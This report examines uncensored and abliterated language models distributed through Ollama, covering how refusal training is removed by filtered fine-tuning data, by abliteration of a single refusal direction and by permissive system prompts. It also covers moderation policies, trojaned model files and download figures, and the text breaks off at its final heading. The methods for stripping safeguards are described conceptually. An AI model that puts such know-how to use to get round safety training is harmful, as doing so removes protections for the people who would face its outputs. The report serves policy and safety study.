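# Uncensored and safety-removed models in Ollama's library

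## What uncensored and abliterated models are

Ollama is a free, open-source program that downloads large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from an online library and runs them on the user's own computer. By July 2023, it could already download Meta's Llama 2 from its own registry, and users didn't need an account or a place on a waiting list (Willison, 2023). *Silent Brothers*, a survey of Ollama installations by the security team SentinelLABS, explains that by default only the machine running Ollama can reach the model. The conversation stays on that machine, with no company in between to log it, filter it or suspend the user.

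Ollama can work this way because some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights, run it and alter it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight models. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not open-weight, so customers send their text to the company's servers and get an answer back.

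Most open-weight chat models have had refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful. Developers start from a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on example instructions paired with good answers, some of which are polite refusals. Few developers publish these examples, but the Allen Institute for AI did for its Tulu 3 model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 topics in Tulu 3's safety data. They include malicious uses, privacy and harmful language, but 20 of the 36, such as incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person with a private life, have little to do with harm.

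Refusal training is stored in the same weights as everything else a model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can undo it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which further training on harmful examples removed the safeguards, and other work in which even harmless training data weakened them. A hosted service can also screen questions and answers with separate filters, but a model running on a home computer usually has no outside filter. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of the people who make and copy uncensored models, defines "uncensoring" as removing the refusal trained into the weights, as opposed to getting around an outside filter.

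An uncensored model is one that has been altered, by any method, so that it refuses little or nothing. People use the word more loosely, applying it to models fine-tuned on data with the refusals filtered out, to abliterated models, whose weights have been edited directly, and to ordinary models prompted with a permissive instruction.

### Filtered data and the Dolphin series

The best-known description of the filtering approach is in Eric Hartford's blog post *Uncensored Models*, which Ollama's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023) dates to May 2023 and recommends to readers. According to Hartford, the open chat models of the time had learned their refusals from ChatGPT. Their developers had built training sets from ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, and models trained on them learned when to refuse and how to word it.

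Some of these inherited refusals were odd. Hartford quotes one from the training data of a model called WizardLM. The instruction is to solve a word puzzle, framed as a spy story, by hiding a short message in the last letters of some quotations about success, and the recorded answer is a refusal to assist with espionage.

Hartford removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as possible from the training data and otherwise trained the model as its original makers had. Bias is harder to recognise than refusals, and a commenter under the post asked whether the filtering would simply substitute Hartford's own bias. The question is fair and applies to every later model whose makers describe its data as free of "alignment and bias".

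George Sung and Jarrad Hope used the same approach to make Llama 2 Uncensored, which Ollama carries in its official library, the set of models it lists under its own name. In its August 2023 post, Ollama asked this model and Meta's original the same questions. The original refused to give a recipe for "dangerously spicy" mayonnaise or name the book that opens with God creating the heavens and the earth. The uncensored version answered both. Filtering out refusals doesn't add knowledge, however. When asked how Tylenol is made, the uncensored version wrongly described a mixture of acetaminophen with aspirin and an antihistamine.

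Dolphin, Hartford's own long-running series, made with various collaborators, grew out of the same idea and applies one recipe to a succession of other developers' base models. Hartford was training a Dolphin on Mixtral soon after the French company Mistral released that model on December 8, 2023, and told users in *dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b* that they were the "sole author" of whatever they generated with it. Hartford and Fernandes wrote in the model card (the description published with a model) for *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2* that filtering had made the model more compliant, even with unethical requests. They advised anyone offering it to the public as a service to add an "alignment layer" first. The card for dphn's *Dolphin 2.2 70B*, an earlier and much larger model, gives the same advice.

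That design makes sense for a company that builds a product around the model and supplies its own rules. It fits Ollama less well, because someone who runs Dolphin at home is both deployer and user, and adds safeguards only if they want them. The download doesn't include any. Ollama's package for the Mixtral-based Dolphin combines 26 gigabytes of weights with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes whatever the user types. The 41-byte prompt tells the model that it is Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant.

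Models trained on filtered data can also still refuse requests. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user complained that a Dolphin built on a Mistral model had declined to explain how to make an illegal drug. Hartford replied that the user had misunderstood "uncensored", which meant that there were "no refusals in the instruct dataset". The base model had leanings of its own, Hartford said, which could not be undone without training on many examples of unethical answers, and Hartford was unwilling to do that. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, makes the same distinction between "de-aligned" training sets, which leave out refusals, and "toxic" ones, which include harmful content.

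So Hartford defines "uncensored" by what a model was trained on, whereas the user who complained was judging the model's output. Most people who download an "uncensored" model presumably understand the word as that user did.

### Abliteration

Abliteration suppresses refusal by editing a model's weights, without retraining it on new examples. It relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity. The uploader huihui_ai, who lists many abliterated models on Ollama's site, credits the developer FailSpy with the original code and technique.

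Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of the 13 open chat models they examined, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Suppressing it made the models comply with harmful requests they had almost always refused. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Since the effect ran both ways, the direction was partly causing the refusals and was not merely a by-product of them.

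The edit also left most other abilities alone. On standard tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, the edited models mostly scored within the margin of error of the originals. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Accuracy on it fell by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse, so perhaps the drop isn't surprising.

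Later research suggests that the "one direction" account of refusal is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety-related refusals were closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as declining a task the model cannot perform. Suppressing one direction left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes related work. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can comply while its internal activity still marks the request as harmful.

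A fairly crude edit still removes most refusals, but all this makes it doubtful that abliteration removes every refusal, or that it removes whatever ability the model has to recognize harm. On several model pages, huihui_ai describes the method as a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation".

Model makers can also combine the two methods. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned a version of Dolphin from the series' creator, and 10a Labs say it was made with both fine-tuning and direct editing. Its reported refusal rate is 2.2%, far below the norm. 10a Labs also cite a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which profiled 8,608 models labelled or built as uncensored and found that such models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

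### Permissive system prompts

The remaining use of "uncensored" involves no change to the weights. A user writes a system prompt telling the model to ignore its usual limits. Strictly speaking, this is still the developer's original model, and deleting the prompt restores its usual behavior.

How well this works depends on the model, and the clearest numbers come from prompts that discourage harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models with and without the developers' default system prompts. The smallest Llama 2, once edited, complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% under Meta's default prompt, which contained explicit safety guidelines. For a Qwen model of the same size, its default prompt made almost no difference. The prompts' wording alone did not seem to explain the gap, and the Llama models may respond more strongly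 to system prompts of any kind.

SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found about 175,000 computers on which Ollama was open to the public internet. At least 201 of them ran standardised "uncensored" prompts, and the true number is probably higher because the scan could read only the prompts that the machines exposed. SentinelLABS did not test how the models answered. Some of those 201 machines may also have been running abliterated models, which would have made the prompt unnecessary.

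### Cases that strain the definitions

Dolphin 3, a later release in Hartford's series, is harder to classify. Ollama's description of the Mixtral-based Dolphin begins with the word "Uncensored", but its page for Dolphin 3 doesn't use the word. That page describes a general-purpose model for businesses that want control over their own system, and includes the line "You decide the alignment." The fuller card, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, links to Hartford's 2023 post and compares the user's responsibility to that of someone holding a knife or a gun, so the makers hadn't disowned the earlier philosophy. But they no longer state that they filtered out refusals, and their listed training data includes the mixture used for Tulu 3, which its developers trained to refuse.

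huihui_ai later published an abliterated Dolphin 3 and called it "an uncensored version". This is weak evidence that the original still refused enough to be worth editing, because huihui_ai has published dozens of abliterated models from nearly every major open-weight family and may have edited Dolphin 3 as a matter of routine. The safest description of Dolphin 3 is a model designed to take its rules from the system prompt. It may or may not refuse much when the prompt contains no rules.

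The label "uncensored" is harder to interpret for R1 1776 because "censored" here refers to subjects that are politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, avoided these subjects, and the American search company Perplexity retrained it to discuss them. According to Ollama, which carries the retrained model in its official library, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics, gathered 40,000 user questions about them, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both call the result "uncensored". The article reports that in Perplexity's test, the original model censored around 85% of sensitive questions and the retrained model censored none.

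Political openness of this kind has little to do with safety refusals. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 and found that it still refused requests about weapons, violence and fraud. Their copy was compressed, meaning that each weight was stored less precisely to save memory, and many of the political refusals had also returned, though the uncompressed model showed none of them. They saw similar refusals on Perplexity's own online service, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Ollama's models also usually come compressed, often more heavily than the copy Rager and colleagues tested, so a maker's claim about how freely a model answers may not hold for the file a user downloads.

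huihui_ai also offers an abliterated version of Perplexity's model, again described as "uncensored". The model has therefore been called uncensored for two different reasons, first because it would talk about Taiwan and then because of an edit aimed at any remaining refusals.

The same uploader, huihui_ai, has also trained models to refuse harmful requests. It trained small Qwen models on 622 harmful instructions, reported that they then refused every one, and recommended them for "high-security applications". Because the models were tested on the same instructions they were trained on, the score is little evidence of how they would handle new requests. Open weights let outsiders add refusals as freely as remove them, and an uploader's name is a poor guide to what a particular model will do. A few other entries in the catalogue, including Kimi K2, carry a note that they are not the abliterated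 version.

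## How Ollama hosts these models and whether it moderates them

Ollama publishes the official library itself. Every other model on its site is in a user namespace, where an account publishes models under its own username. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, a model's full address includes the user or organisation that published it, and the Ollama program fills in "library" when someone leaves that part out. A model name without a username therefore refers to a model in the official library.

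Both places have uncensored models. The official library has Llama 2 Uncensored, and in December 2025 it also listed eight Dolphin models, ranging from 1.1 to 120 billion weights. Ollama's one-line descriptions labeled four of them "uncensored", the ones based on Mistral, Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi and the coding model StarCoder2.

The largest collection described here is in a user namespace, huihui_ai. In June 2026 it had nearly 100 entries, about 80 of them with "abliterated" or "abliterate" in the name. The entries ranged from a Gemma with 270 million weights, small enough for almost any computer, to a version of Kimi K2 with a trillion, which hardly anyone could run at home. They included edited copies of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and of a model that its maker had already labelled for "offensive security", meaning authorised hacking to find weaknesses.

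The official library's uncensored models are also older. By December 2025, Ollama had not updated any of the eight Dolphin models for at least 11 months, whereas huihui_ai was still revising an abliterated Gemma 4 in June 2026. New uncensored models seem to reach Ollama's users mainly through user namespaces.

### How a model gets onto the site

*Importing a Model*, in Ollama's documentation, describes how to publish a model. The user opens an account and registers a public key, a code the site uses to recognise uploads from that user's computer. The user then adds their username to the model's name and uploads the model, after which other people can download and run it.

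Ollama doesn't describe any review between a model's upload and its first download, or any check of the model's licence. At this stage it only cautions users to be comfortable with their username, since it will appear in the name of every model they publish. Ollama may run checks on its servers that it doesn't describe, but someone following the instructions would expect a model to be available straight away.

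Uploaders also don't need to have made the model themselves. The same page suggests Hugging Face as a place to find models to import, so someone can repackage or copy another person's altered model and redistribute it using only the ordinary publishing steps.

Users can also bypass Ollama's site. rollama's *Hugging Face Models*, a guide for people who run Ollama from the statistics language R, explains that Ollama can download models directly from Hugging Face. The models must be in GGUF, a file format that packages a model for use on ordinary computers. If Ollama deleted every abliterated model from its site, its program could still run the copies on Hugging Face, so what Ollama's users can get also depends on Hugging Face's rules.

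Ollama could control what appears on its own site by choosing what to list, removing what others upload, scanning files for malware, and enforcing models' licences.

### Choosing what to list

Ollama has this control over the official library but does not seem to have published criteria for using it. The introductory page of its code repository, in the December 2025 version (Ollama, 2025), simply refers readers to the library for the models it supports.

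Ollama chose to include the Dolphin models and to describe them as "uncensored", which works as a selling point. It also recommended uncensored models in its August 2023 post. A user's copy of Ollama's repository page lists Llama 2 Uncensored in a short table of example models for newcomers, alongside Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 4.

Ollama knew that its official library included uncensored models, and it evidently doesn't consider a lack of refusals a reason to exclude a model. The Dolphin listings don't show whether Ollama would exclude a model advertised for crime.

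### Removing models under the terms of service

Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in March, prohibits users from transmitting "harmful, offensive, or illegal content", which is the closest thing Ollama has to a content rule. The terms apply to both the website and the software. Users must be at least 18 and may use the services only for lawful purposes. They may not infringe other people's rights, try to break into Ollama's systems or use its services to develop competing products.

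It is unclear whether that last prohibition covers a model that merely could produce such content. It arguably does, because uploading a model is a kind of transmission, the terms don't define "content", and "harmful" is a broad word.

But a model is a file of numbers, and it produces no harmful text until someone prompts it. The ownership terms use "content" for what users create with Ollama's services and also mention "inputs or outputs", which fits text much better than weights. The broad reading would also cover almost any capable model, since almost any could produce something harmful or offensive, including the originals, whose refusals can be removed. And if a lack of refusals were enough to make a model "harmful content", Ollama would be breaking its own rule with Llama 2 Uncensored. The narrower reading therefore seems more likely, though only Ollama or an arbitrator could settle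 the point.

On that reading, the prohibition still applies to some of what people upload. A model's page can include a written description, and a package can include a system prompt. Both are content in the ordinary sense, so the prohibition would cover either one if it promoted a crime or contained illegal material. It would presumably also cover a file with hidden malware.

Ollama's ban on transmitting harmful text has little to do with what people generate on their own computers, where the company doesn't see it. The ban makes most sense for the models Ollama hosts in the cloud, where the company processes prompts and responses, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026).

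Other companies have written rules that fit AI tools better than Ollama's do. GitHub, the code-hosting site, prohibits projects that encourage, promote or are "designed for" using language models or other synthetic media tools to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub considers a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. Ollama's terms have no equivalent rule. Such a rule would allow most uncensored models but prohibit one whose maker advertised it for abuse.

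Ollama reserves the right to suspend or terminate a user's access for breaking its terms, for fraudulent or illegal activity, or "for any other reason with notice". The last ground lets Ollama close an account that publishes uncensored models, however the word "content" in the terms is interpreted. The terms also provide for removing material that infringes copyright and for terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

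Much of the remaining text places responsibility on the user. Users alone must check a model's output before relying on it, and they must cover Ollama's costs if their use of the service leads to a legal claim. Ollama limits its own liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months, or to $100 if the user owed nothing.

Ollama offers few obvious ways to complain about a model. Its terms list a contact for copyright and trademark complaints and a general address for questions. Its *Security* policy gives an email address for reporting software flaws and doesn't mention user-uploaded models.

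A brief search found no Ollama policy on uncensored models, no newer terms, no dedicated way to report a model, no documented removal, and no statement on the subject from the company's founders or maintainers. Ollama could still have removed models without announcing it, and outsiders might never have noticed.

The huihui_ai catalogue is better evidence of what Ollama tolerates. By June 2026, dozens of its abliterated models had been on the site for about a year or longer, under names that made clear what they were. It seems more likely that Ollama knows about them and doesn't mind than that nobody there had looked, because the account is large and its catalogue is public.

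### Scanning for malware

Malware is a separate problem from a lack of refusals, since any model's file can be infected. The two problems have occurred together, however, because people who want uncensored models often download them from strangers.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a November 26 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models from two uploaders. Two of the files contained a Windows trojan, which gives an attacker remote access to a computer. The other three were meant to trick AI agents into downloading and running a script. By the next day, the five models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times. The title calls these downloads victims, although Düzgün acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people, and nobody knows how many computers were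 infected.

All five files were advertised as uncensored or abliterated, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, an article on the German site KIberblick. One had "Huihui" in its name, presumably to borrow the reputation of the well-known uploader. Cornelißen also found a copy of one of the files in a user namespace on Ollama. The copy was still available on November 29, with 173 downloads, although Hugging Face had disabled all five of its repositories by then. Cornelißen did not download the model but compared the file's digital fingerprint with the one Düzgün had published, and the two matched exactly.

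This shows that a malicious file got past whatever checks Ollama runs on uploads, if it runs any. Ollama doesn't appear to have published anything about scanning uploads. The delay is weaker evidence, because only two days had passed since Düzgün's report and possibly nobody had told Ollama about the copy.

*Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that the security company Protect AI checks models on Hugging Face for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. But Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan only covers files under 2 gigabytes. Even the smaller version of Llama 2 Uncensored is 3.8 gigabytes, so a limit of that size would exclude many of the models people download to run at home. An outside researcher reported the five files, two of which had been online for days.

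Cornelißen advises checking the account behind a model as well as the model's name, because anyone who downloads an altered model has to trust the person who altered it as well as the original developer. On Ollama's site, users largely have to do this checking themselves. Cornelißen doesn't conclude that uncensored models are generally malicious.

### Enforcing licences

Ollama's page for Llama 2 Uncensored includes Meta's Llama 2 licence, dated July 18, 2023, and Meta's acceptable use policy. The policy forbids using Llama 2 for violence, illegal drugs, weapons development and malware, among other things, but the makers of Llama 2 Uncensored trained it not to refuse requests for help with these things.

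The policy governs how people use the model, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. Meta's licence requires anyone who uses Llama 2 to comply with the policy, and anyone who passes on the model or a work derived from it to include a copy of the licence. These terms don't require a derived model to refuse requests. Using Llama 2 Uncensored to write malware breaks the policy, as does getting Meta's original model to write it through clever prompting.

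The makers of the uncensored version do not seem to be in breach either, though one could argue that they are, because Meta also forbids people to "allow others" to use Llama 2 in these ways. Meta released a base version of Llama 2 without refusal training under the same licence, so it probably did not mean to require that every copy be able to refuse requests.

Enforcement would be up to Meta, which, like Ollama, can't see what happens on a private computer. Meta could object to the distribution of a derived model and send Ollama a copyright complaint, which the terms provide for. But the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, so a complaint might not succeed. Ollama's publishing instructions don't ask uploaders to show that they complied with the original developer's licence, and the company doesn't seem to have published anything about checking this.

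Many newer models have few licence terms to enforce. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Anyone may alter R1 and publish the result if they keep the copyright notice, so publishing an abliterated copy doesn't in itself break the licence.

### How Hugging Face compares

Hugging Face has published far more about moderation than Ollama has. Its content policy is dated April 10, 2025, and *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page in the ConductAtlas archive, had recorded no change to it by October 2026. Hugging Face can remove or disable content and suspend or terminate accounts, and users who disagree with a decision can write to a complaints address. According to ConductAtlas, the company also reserves the right to moderate material outside its listed categories as the technology changes.

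Ollama's terms are vague where they deal with what a model could do. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that it "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Another rule, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

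Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Moderation* page, the person picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. Complaints about individual comments go to the company's moderators instead. The public format fits *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), in which Hugging Face said it preferred to let users and repository owners resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". It also lets outsiders see what people have objected to, which they cannot do when complaints go to Ollama's general email address.

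How Hugging Face applies all this to uncensored models is much less clear. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", which is the name of a popular tool for removing refusals. Stokel-Walker points out that a model stripped of its safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for attacks. The rule on unauthorised access therefore may not cover most of these models.

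In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive hacking. It seems to have straightforwardly applied the "designed to" rule, treating the marketing as evidence of the model's purpose. But when Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which people could download after accepting some conditions. Its maker reported that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

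Other uploaders' models are harder to reconcile with the policy. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative still on the site described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types, in their tests. If the ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code applies to any model, it ought to apply to that one. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. It may act mainly on complaints or have been slow to reach the rest, but uploaders can't tell from the policy which models will stay up.

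## How widely the models are used, and for what

Nobody has a direct count of the people who use uncensored models. The models run on users' own computers, and their developers can't see what anyone asks them, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Researchers have instead counted downloads, copies, exposed servers and software projects, which are indirect evidence of use.

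### Pulls from Ollama

Ollama's site shows the number of pulls, or recorded downloads, for each model. In December 2025, it showed about 6.6 million pulls for the eight Dolphin models in Ollama's official library. Dolphin 3, which Ollama didn't describe as uncensored, had 3.5 million of them. The four models that Ollama described as uncensored had about 2.2 million.

By May 2026, Ollama's displayed total for the same eight models had nearly doubled, to 12.6 million pulls. The increase is probably weak evidence of demand for Dolphin, because nearly all of it went to the older models in the series. Dolphin 3 gained only about 0.3 million pulls.

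Obscure ordinary models grew just as fast. Between an earlier Ollama list, from around September 2025, and May, the "uncensored" model DolphinCoder gained about 834,000 pulls. Over the same months, the coding model Stable Code gained 841,000, the mathematics model WizardMath gained 821,000, and a version of Llama 3 adapted for long texts gained 822,000. Each had started with fewer than 152,000. People choosing models individually are unlikely to produce such similar gains, but an automated program that repeatedly downloaded the whole library might. The December figure is therefore a better guide to Dolphin's popularity, though it may also include automated downloads.

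Llama 2 Uncensored went from 1.3 million pulls to 2.6 million over the same period, and Ollama still showed 2.6 million in June. Some of that rise presumably has the same cause. Ollama also describes three less popular models in its official library as uncensored, namely Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, WizardLM Uncensored and EverythingLM. Together with Llama 2 Uncensored and the whole Dolphin series, they had about 17.5 million pulls by May, or 2% of the official library's roughly 860 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 114.1 million.

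Abliterated models have far fewer pulls. In spring 2026 the most popular model from huihui_ai, an edited DeepSeek-R1, had about 673,000. The next had 175,000, and dozens had fewer than 5,000. The whole catalogue had about 1.8 million. The table compares some of these models with the originals in the official library.

| Model | Original, May 2026 | huihui_ai's abliterated version, spring 2026 | Abliterated pulls as a share of the original's |
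|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 million | 672,800 | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 36.5 million | 79,300 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 28.5 million | 175,300 | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | 9.5 million | 37,800 | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9.3 million | 135,600 | 1.5% |

These shares are rough, because other accounts may offer their own edited versions of the same models and automated downloads may have inflated the originals' counts. Still, the gap is so wide that abliterated models are very likely a small part of what people download from Ollama.

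Pull counts don't show how many people use a model. Someone who downloads a model onto three computers may add three pulls, and someone who tries a model once and deletes it counts as much as someone who uses it every day. One pull can also supply many people if the model runs on a shared server. The counts on Ollama's site don't include copies that people get from Hugging Face.

The counts on Hugging Face have similar problems. Sokhansanj (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025) notes that a user who runs a model on a new device or a fresh cloud machine has to download it again. By September 2025, the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million recorded downloads, though about a tenth of the repositories had no figures. One ordinary model, a small Qwen 2.5, had 38.4 million. The survey's search terms included "roleplay", so it may cover some models that nobody altered to stop refusals.

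### Servers open to the internet

The SentinelLABS and Censys scan covered computers running Ollama, so it is a closer measure of use than a download count. Over 293 days it recorded 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. According to SentinelLABS, 36% of the machines appeared in only one observation, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

The 201 machines with standardised "uncensored" prompts were about 0.1% of the total. This figure doesn't measure the share of Ollama's users who run uncensored models, because the count is a minimum and omits abliterated models run without such a prompt.

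The machines aren't a fair sample of Ollama's users either. The scan found only machines on which somebody had changed Ollama's default setting, so it would miss a person chatting privately with a Dolphin model on a laptop.

SentinelLABS ranked the families of models on these machines, and Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 came first, second and third by every counting method it used. But the ranking doesn't show how many of the models were altered, because an abliterated Llama still belongs to the Llama family. The scan is weaker evidence of how popular uncensored models are than of a security problem, which is that strangers can use other people's machines without paying or logging in.

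### Originals and copies on Hugging Face

10a Labs made the most detailed survey of where uncensored models come from and who copies them. They searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything published by 15 accounts already known for such models. They found 17,727 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and reject about 30% as irrelevant.

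Of the 12,360 that remained, 10a Labs counted 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as redistributed copies, usually compressed for home computers. The rest were merged models and datasets. 10a Labs put the ratio at 2.4 copies for each original.

The number of copies per original varies widely around this average. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of huihui_ai's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without huihui_ai, the average falls to about 1.9. The model that Venice.ai commissioned from Dolphin's creator had 73 copies, and some originals may well have had none.

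At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of those had published only one. Copying was more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest of these accounts, mradermacher, takes requests from users and had published 2,905 copies using a partly automated process.

Making the originals has also become much easier. Heretic, released in November 2025, automates abliteration. 10a Labs found that the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month before its release to about 338 a month afterwards. WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures measure supply, and many of the new models may have hardly any users.

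10a Labs conclude from the widespread copying that uncensored models remain available after the originals are removed. If Hugging Face deletes an original, copies remain in other accounts and on other sites, including Ollama. This must be true of any model that somebody else has already copied, and no website can delete the files on people's own computers.

The study's example is weaker than the general argument. The account Triangle104 had published 936 of the copies and disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the study's data. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't report having looked for each one. It also didn't count how many of the 3,471 originals were on Ollama.

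*Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives better evidence. It searched five other hosting sites, not including Ollama, for the models it had found on Hugging Face. It found about a third of them (3,826 of 11,598) on at least one of those sites. Ollama did host the infected file described earlier, which Cornelißen could still find there after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

Copies on Hugging Face are still subject to its rules, so the company could remove them along with the original if it searched for them. 10a Labs point out that a few accounts do most of the copying, so action against those accounts would reduce availability more than action against the models' makers. Such action would make the models harder to find in a convenient format, even if it could not get rid of them.

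### How often the altered models comply

Two of these studies also tested samples of the models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. 10a Labs quotes a figure of 74.1%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.

GPT-5 graded the answers, and Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand, agreeing with GPT-5 on the exact category 99.3% of the time. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from a range of families, so 80% isn't an estimate for the typical download. The five unaltered models also varied a good deal. One, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from R1, complied with 39% of the requests.

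*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a similar result with different models and requests. The 84 uncensored models tested answered 69.3% of harmful requests without a stock phrase of refusal, compared with 23.1% for 22 ordinary models. The rate for the abliterated models in this sample was 68.0%, up from 12.5% for the models they were made from. Both studies tested models from Hugging Face, and neither tested Ollama's own packages.

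### Software built on the models

10a Labs searched GitHub for projects that mention uncensored models. It sorted 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to one. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each, and 92 projects were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

Dolphin models powered 499 of the applications, or 30%, and huihui_ai's models powered 109. Most of the applications seem to be small. All of them together had about 11,600 stars, or about seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. GitHub doesn't show how many people run a project, and some developers may have published their applications and never used them again.

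10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. For example, one GitHub user had published a hacking assistant and a malware generator that both ran on a Mixtral-based Dolphin model. 10a Labs classed the other 75% as ambiguous because their functions could serve harmful or legitimate purposes.

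The 25% figure is uncertain because a language model made the classifications in a single pass. 10a Labs acknowledge that no person checked them and that they didn't measure the error rate. It is also hard to judge from a project's description whether a hacking tool is meant for criminals or for people testing their own systems.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports a much lower figure, based on human review. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged that most had benign purposes and that 14, or 6%, were built for malicious services. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, which the study counts as malicious, and none were for hacking.

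The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the manual review covered fewer, earlier projects and defined malice differently. The later projects may really have been worse. But the two results differ fourfold and no human checked the higher one, so 25% isn't an established rate. Neither figure measures how much of people's actual use is harmful.

### Ollama's part in the growth

10a Labs also argue that the number of applications grew more because Ollama made the models easy to use than because there were more models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared, so the many new models that followed Heretic can't have started it.

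That rules out one explanation but doesn't establish the other. 10a Labs say the growth coincided with Ollama's "maturation" as a source of models, but they don't date or measure it, and Ollama had been distributing models since 2023. Other things may have changed in 2025. Open-weight models had improved, and AI coding assistants had made it easier to produce a small GitHub project of any kind.

10a Labs' second piece of evidence is that 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their introductory file, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Ollama is clearly an important route for these projects, but 10a Labs didn't look at a comparison group, so we don't know whether it is more important to them than to other projects. If 43% of all GitHub projects that run AI locally mention Ollama, the figure reflects Ollama's general popularity. Similarly, if the total number of applications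 using local models also grew fivefold over the same period, the growth in uncensored ones needs no separate explanation.

10a Labs attributes Dolphin's popularity mainly to its place in Ollama's official library, where a developer can add it to a project with a single command. huihui_ai's models are also on Ollama, but in a user namespace, and far fewer applications use them, which fits the idea that an official listing matters. But Dolphin is also older and had a following on Hugging Face, so it might have been more widely used even without the official listing.

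The data also stop in early March 2026, only about four months after Heretic's release. Developers may need longer than that to build applications on the new models, so the larger supply could still matter. The claim that easy access drives use is plausible and consistent with 10a Labs' evidence, but 10a Labs hasn't shown that Ollama caused the growth.

### Criminal and other uses

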